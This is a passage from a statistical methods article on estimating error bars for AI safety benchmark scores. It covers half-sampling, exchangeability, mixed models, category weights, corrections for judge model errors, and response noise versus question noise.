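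Half-samples can still work if the tester draws the goals at random within each category and gives every model the same goals and the same attack budget. Each half then contains whole goals, with all the prompts derived from them. But if the tester reuses on one goal whatever worked on earlier ones, successes depend on one another, even across categories, and balanced half-samples would leave the resulting covariance out of the error bar. To avoid this, the tester can start the attack afresh for each goal, or develop it on separate goals and freeze it before the test. In the second case, the error bar applies only to that finished attack. Another development run might have produced a stronger or weaker attack, and the tester can't estimate that variation from a single run.

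### Prompts as draws from a hypothetical population

An evaluator without a sampling frame can still defend the usual error bars by assuming, as Miller does, that the prompts resemble random draws from a larger population. This assumption is usually called exchangeability. Prompts in a category are exchangeable if the evaluator knows nothing before the test that would make one more likely than another to draw a harmful response. In a long series of exchangeable prompts, the results behave like independent draws with the same unknown failure rate.

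This assumption is often reasonable for comparing error bars of different sizes. A benchmark could easily have contained other prompts, and a score from ten prompts deserves less trust than a score from 1,000, a difference that would be hidden if no error bar were reported.

McCarthy was more cautious. He wrote that a survey sampler can normally control only the step from the sample to the finite population, because any definition of the infinite population beyond it will usually be "blurred and indistinct". Going further takes professional judgement and comparison with other studies. He cited the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey, who described inference as a bridge in two spans, with the population studied as an island in the middle. Statistics provides the span from the data to the island, but the span to the far shore has to come from knowledge of the subject.

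For AILuminate, the random draw justifies generalizing from the 12,000 prompts to the pool. An evaluator who leaves out the finite population correction generalizes further, to all the prompts that the same three suppliers might have written, which requires exchangeability. Statistics can't justify generalizing from there to the requests that real attackers make. MLCommons gathered some evidence on this last step when 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, but these checks don't show how much wider or narrower the error bar should be.

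Exchangeability also doesn't solve the selection problem. Even if the 100 prompts that broke model A are exchangeable with one another, they represent a hypothetical population of prompts that break A. The error bar would be valid for that population but misleading for any general comparison of A with B. Evaluators therefore have to describe how the prompts got into the benchmark. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that authors justify how they selected problems and, if the selection wasn't random, discuss how far the conclusions generalize.

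### Mixed models

Another reply to McCarthy's concern is to model how the results arise instead of relying on how the prompts were selected. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), for example, treats each prompt's difficulty as a draw from an unknown distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread from the responses.

NIST uses a more detailed version called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form for safety tests, π_ij is the probability that model j gives a harmful response to prompt i, and

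log[π_ij / (1 − π_ij)] = a_j + b_i

where a_j is the model's general tendency to fail and b_i is the prompt's tendency to cause failures. The b_i are random draws, usually from a normal distribution. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed terms for the models with random terms for the prompts. With several models and repeated runs, the method can separate prompts that break almost every model from prompts that break a model only occasionally.

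NIST tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three capability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed model estimated about the same generalized accuracy as simpler methods but with narrower intervals. The simple average had the widest intervals, and averaging repeated runs for each question gave intermediate ones. Simulations also supported the method when its assumptions fit the data.

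The estimates can reveal weaknesses in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments were logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, while answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic task. A safety evaluator could use the same analysis to find out whether a model fails in a category because a few prompts nearly always break it or because many prompts occasionally do.

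The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simplest statistical model assumes that a prompt dangerous for one AI system is equally dangerous for the others, after allowing for each system's general tendency to fail. Attacks that work on only one system violate this assumption, although an evaluator can add terms for them. The evaluator can use residuals and other checks to detect a poor fit to the existing prompts, but not to determine whether future attackers' prompts will resemble them.

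A mixed model also cannot recover information that selection removed. If it is fit only to the 100 prompts that broke A, it will estimate that A is much less safe than B. Adding A's results for the other 900 prompts corrects the estimate for A, but the mixed model would still have to estimate B's behavior on those prompts from an assumption about how A's and B's failures relate. Running B on even a random sample of them would replace this assumption with data.

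### Choosing the category weights

Even a perfect sampling frame would not determine the category weights if the score is meant to express how bad the failures are. AILuminate gives the same weight to defamation as to indiscriminate weapons. A working group chose its hazards by consensus, and these choices also affect the weights. Splitting nonviolent crimes into fraud and hacking, for instance, would double the weight of nonviolent crimes if every category still had 1,000 prompts. Hazards outside the list, such as bias, have zero weight.

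Changing the weights can reverse a comparison. AILuminate has five physical hazards, five nonphysical ones and two contextual ones, sexual content and specialized advice. According to Ghosh and colleagues, users can exclude a contextual hazard if it isn't relevant to their application. Suppose two models have these invented rates in every category of a group:

| | Physical | Nonphysical | Contextual | All 12 hazards | Without contextual hazards |
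|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1% | 4% | 10% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Model Y | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3.17% | 3.0% |

Y's rate is 0.58 points lower than X's on all 12 hazards combined, but 0.5 points higher without the contextual ones. Even if we treat the two models' errors as independent, the standard error of each difference is only about 0.23 points, so both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, in opposite directions. A larger sample of prompts would make each result more certain but would not help anyone choose between the two.

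A half-sample error bar is calculated with the weights held fixed, so it doesn't reflect disagreement about them. Publishing the rate for each category lets readers apply their own weights, and an evaluator can also report the overall score under a few plausible alternatives. Whatever the weights, the overall rate lies between the lowest and highest category rates. If the evaluator wants one headline figure, it is best to fix the weights before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards can favour one model, much as choosing prompts by their results can.

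In some cases the weights are partly a matter of fact. A company may want its score to reflect how often its own users make each type of harmful request, and it can estimate these shares from a random sample of m such requests. The estimated weights then have a sampling error of their own, which adds

Σ W_h (p_h − p)² / m

to the variance. The sum is the same between-category variation that stratification removed from the pooled formula. In the AILuminate example with rates of 1% and 10%, suppose the company sampled 1,000 harmful requests and found them evenly spread over the 12 hazards. The uncertain weights would raise the standard error from 0.139 to 0.175 points. The resulting score would describe how often the model fails on the company's mix of requests, with a request for defamation still counting as much as a request for help with a weapon.

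## Judge errors and run-to-run variation

A judge that mislabels responses can shift a score much further than a different draw of prompts would. Suppose a model's true harmful-completion rate is 4%, and the judge flags 5% of safe responses and misses 10% of harmful ones. The judge then correctly flags 3.6% of all responses and wrongly flags another 4.8%, so the observed rate is 8.4%. With 12,000 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.25 points and the 95% interval runs from 7.9% to 8.9%, far above the true rate. Adding prompts would narrow the interval around 8.4% without moving it toward 4%.

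### Which errors enter the contrasts

Some judge errors widen the error bar. Chance partly determines which safe responses the judge flags, so the false flags fall unevenly on the two halves of a category. With a perfect judge, the standard error for a rate of 4% would be 0.18 points, and the judge's errors raise it to 0.25. Half-samples include this increase automatically because they use the judge's uncorrected labels. They include independent randomness in the model's responses for the same reason.

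The judge's bias mostly cancels. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and e the share of safe responses that it flags. If the true rate is π, the expected observed rate is

p = sπ + e(1 − π) = e + (s − e)π

The judge adds the same e to both halves of a category, so e cancels when the evaluator subtracts one half from the other. The resulting difference is the true contrast multiplied by s − e, plus chance errors. Half-samples therefore estimate how much the 8.4% would vary with other prompts, but they don't measure the gap between 8.4% and 4%.

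This judge overstates the rate of harmful responses whenever the true rate is below one third. A model that never gave a harmful response would score about 5%, which is fifty times the limit for AILuminate's Excellent grade.

Survey statisticians have the same problem with interviewers, who can influence the answers they record. In *The Effects of Measurement Errors on Variance Estimation*, Ernst and Wolter (1987) show that balanced half-samples fully account for such errors in the variance of a weighted total if the errors in different sampling units are unrelated, for instance because each interviewer works within one unit. They also describe a survey with a single interviewer, which resembles a benchmark with one judge model. The survey estimates the ratio of two quantities that both have a true value of 3 for everyone. Half of the available interviewers add 1 to the first quantity and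 subtract 1 from the second, and the others do the reverse. The estimate is therefore either 2 or ½, with a variance of 9/16. But within one survey, every respondent has the same recorded answers, so the estimated variance is zero at any sample size.

### AILuminate's error band

AILuminate's error band covers only judge error, the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues observed. Its upper and lower ends come from the judge's false-safe rate (harmful responses it labels safe) and its false-unsafe rate (safe responses it labels harmful). Most tested systems rarely give harmful responses, so MLCommons designed the judge to miss as few of them as possible. This gave it a high false-unsafe rate, so the scores are probably too high. For the invented judge, removing the false flags would lower the score from 8.4% to 3.6%, while adding the missed responses would raise it to 8.8%.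 Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's band can span several grades.

They also argue that the relative score greatly reduces the effect of judge errors on grades, because the same judge scores the reference system. This helps only partly in the invented case. If the reference's true rate is 8%, its measured rate is 11.8%. The true ratio is 0.5, which earns a Very Good, but the measured ratio is 8.4/11.8 = 0.71, which earns a Good. False flags add a similar amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The measured difference between the systems is more accurate, at 3.4 points instead of 4, because subtraction cancels e and leaves only the factor s − e = 0.85.

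### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

π = (p − e) / (s − e)

In the example, this gives (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 4%. The standard error must also be divided by 0.85, which raises it to 0.30 points and gives an interval from 3.4% to 4.6%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − e is small. If a judge flagged 50% of harmful responses and 40% of safe ones, the correction would multiply every sampling error by ten.

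Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each simulated test had 1,000 answers, plus 200 with human labels for estimating the judge's error rates. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error offset each other. Intervals corrected for the judge's errors contained it close to 95% of the time.

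The estimated error rates add their own uncertainty. If people label m_0 safe and m_1 harmful responses, separately from the n test responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² e(1 − e)/m_0 + π² s(1 − s)/m_1] / (s − e)²

With 500 human-labelled responses of each kind, the standard error in the example rises to 1.14 points and the interval runs from 1.8% to 6.2%. About 93% of the variance comes from the 500 safe responses used to estimate e. The 12,000 benchmark prompts contribute only about 7%, so a larger benchmark would barely narrow the interval.

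### Recomputing the correction in each half-sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the test responses and the human-labelled responses are independent when it derives the correction's large-sample behaviour. This assumption fails if people label some of the benchmark's own responses. Half-samples account for the overlap if each human label stays in the same half as its prompt. For each half-sample, the evaluator recomputes the observed rate and both error rates, applies the correction, and subtracts the full-sample corrected score.

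For example, one half-sample might have an observed rate of 8.6%, and its human labels might give s = 88% and e = 5.4%. The corrected rate is then 3.2/82.6 = 3.9%. If the evaluator instead kept the full-sample values of s = 90% and e = 5%, the result would be 4.2%. Keeping these values fixed in every half-sample leaves out their uncertainty and usually makes the error bar too small.

A random sample of 1,000 responses would include only about 40 harmful ones, leaving about 20 in each half-sample to estimate s. For a safer model, some half-samples might contain no harmful responses, which would leave s undefined. Fay's method avoids this by changing the responses' weights instead of dropping any.

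If the human labels come from a separate set, such as responses from earlier models, dividing the benchmark doesn't change the error rates. The half-sample variance estimate would then omit the 93% of the variance that comes from estimating e, so the labelled set needs its own replicates.

Opsomer and Erciulescu (2021) developed a method for this situation in *Replication variance estimation after sample-based calibration*, while working on two 2016 US surveys of hunting, fishing and wildlife watching. They adjusted one survey to match population figures estimated from the other. Their method randomly matches the replicates of the two surveys and repeats the adjustment in each pair, with a scaling factor for differences between the replication methods. Suppose a benchmark has 16 half-samples and its labelled set has 8. The evaluator takes the 8 sets of error rates, multiplies their deviations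 from the full-sample rates by √(16/8) = 1.41, and uses the rescaled rates in 8 of the benchmark's half-samples. The other 8 use the full-sample rates. *calibrate to sample* documents an R function for the survey version, whose users have to fix the random matching to reproduce a result.

An evaluator who has both files can treat the labelled set as extra categories, with their own columns in a larger Hadamard matrix. The labelled set should be divided into many pairs, because if its safe responses were split into only two halves, that single contrast would contribute 93% of the variance and the variance estimate would have barely more than one degree of freedom.

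The bootstrap can also do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study resampled the 82 papers, redrew the judge's two accuracy rates from binomial distributions and recomputed the correction.

All these methods assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new responses as on the labelled ones. If a new model's cautious answers made the judge flag 7% of safe responses instead of 5%, the observed rate would be 10.3% and the corrected rate 6.3%, although the true rate is still 4%. The labelled set can still contain a larger share of harmful responses than the benchmark, because the correction uses separate error rates for harmful and safe responses.

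### Using human labels more efficiently

The correction isn't always the best use of human labels. The table compares four ways to use 1,000 of them in the example, assuming the judge also labels all 12,000 responses.

| Responses that people label | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 safe, 500 harmful | Corrected judge rate | 1.14 |
| 885 safe, 115 harmful | Corrected judge rate | 0.89 |
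| 1,000 at random | Human labels alone | 0.62 |
| 1,000 in proportion to the judge's labels | Weighted human labels | 0.51 |

The 885 to 115 split follows a rule from Lee and colleagues, who also work out when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. To do this, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and harmful responses must be right about 97% of the time when the true rate is 4%, and 99% when it is 1%, even with unlimited test responses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of chatbot answers, though the result was better on an easier benchmark.

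For the last row, people would label about 84 of the responses that the judge flagged and 916 of the others. The evaluator then averages the rates that people found in the two groups, weighting each by the group's share of the benchmark. The judge only sorts the responses, so its errors make the estimate less precise without biasing it. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with this kind of design. With ten groups based on the judge's scores, the best additional linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in the main tests. More elaborate designs, which used early labels to choose which responses to label next, often gave better estimates on a question-answering dataset, but their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

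### How much the choice of judge matters

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much AILuminate scores depend on the judge. Messing had three judge models label four models' responses to 36 demonstration prompts, 141 usable responses in all. Messing also varied the judges' instructions, using five wordings, and their temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The table shows the sources of variance in the average score.

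| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions by itself | Under 0.5% |
| Repeating the same judgement | Under 0.5% |

The judges' temperature setting had a negligible effect. The study varied the judges' instructions and settings but kept the responses fixed, so it doesn't show how much a tested model's behaviour depends on temperature or on the wording of a harmful request.

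Half-samples of the 141 responses would leave out the 56% of total variation that comes from the choice of judge and from how the judges respond to the instructions, so the standard error would be at least a third too small. A larger benchmark would make this worse, because adding prompts reduces the variation from responses but not from judges. Messing projects that three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Increasing to five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

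Whether the error bar should include the choice of judge depends on what the score is meant to describe. If a benchmark's rules specify one judge, the choice adds no variation to the score. Messing also finds that the wider intervals are too conservative for a fixed panel. They are more appropriate for a claim about how harmful any reasonable judge would find the responses. Even then, agreement between judges isn't evidence of accuracy. If all three judges wrongly flagged the same 5% of safe responses, those errors would make the score too high without adding any variance between judges.

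### Question noise and response noise

A model can refuse a harmful request on one run and comply on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this response noise from question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If prompt i draws a harmful response with probability π_i, and the average of these probabilities is p, then

p(1 − p) = average of (π_i − p)² + average of π_i(1 − π_i)

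The first average is the question variance and the second is the response variance. Their sum is the ordinary binomial variance of one label, so an error bar based on one response per prompt already includes both. Adding a separate term for response noise would count it twice.

With K independent responses to each of N prompts, the variance of the average score is

variance = (question variance + response variance / K) / N

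Suppose 10% of 12,000 prompts each have a 40% chance of drawing a harmful response and the rest never draw one. The overall rate is 4%, the question variance is 0.0144 and the response variance is 0.0240.

| Responses per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.118 |
| Unlimited | 0.110 |

Collecting five responses per prompt reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of prompts, but takes 60,000 responses instead of 24,000. Repeats still make sense when new prompts are expensive to write. Repeats would not reduce the standard error at all if the same 4% of prompts always failed, and would reduce it as much as new prompts if every prompt had the same 4% chance of failing.

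Repeats help more in comparisons between similar models. Such models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the question noise cancels in the difference between their scores, while the response noise doesn't. Using 1,000 answers to each MATH-500 question, Wang found that the standard error from response noise in these comparisons was typically about twice that from question noise. Another comparison used SWE-bench Verified results for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive training checkpoints increased the gap between them from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Both benchmarks measure capability, and the balance between response noise and question noise may differ for a safety test in which a few prompts cause most of the failures.

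Lowering the temperature doesn't replace repeated runs. On CRUXEval, a programming benchmark, response noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. At a low temperature, a prompt that would fail 40% of the time may always fail or never fail, which turns response noise into question noise. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's average failure rate.

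To estimate the question variance, an evaluator has to subtract the estimated response variance divided by K, the number of answers per prompt, from the variance of the prompt averages, because each average still contains response noise. When Wang compared models on MATH-500 using five answers per question, omitting this correction gave a typical error of 70% in the question variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

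Repeating each prompt doesn't remove the judge's bias. Averaging ten responses per prompt still gives an expected score of 8.4% in the earlier example. Counting a prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of the ten responses makes the bias much worse. If the false flags are independent, a model that never gives a harmful response would still fail about 40% of the prompts (1 − 0.95^10).

### Keeping repeats in the same half

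Repeated responses to one prompt form a family, like variants of one seed, so they all belong in the same half. Suppose an evaluator collects ten responses to each of the 12,000 prompts in the last example and puts five from each prompt in each half. Both halves contain the same prompts, so the question noise cancels and the estimated standard error is about 0.045 points instead of the correct 0.118. Shuffling all 120,000 responses individually gives about 0.057, still less than half the correct figure.

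The figure of 0.045 correctly describes how much the score would change if the evaluator reran the same 12,000 prompts. Some benchmarks publish error bars of this kind. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks, has a leaderboard whose intervals include only variation between reruns. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

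The simplest way to keep repeats together is to average each prompt's labels before dividing the benchmark. The half-sample calculation stays the same, except that each prompt has a rate between 0 and 1 instead of a single label. The same applies when several judges label one response.
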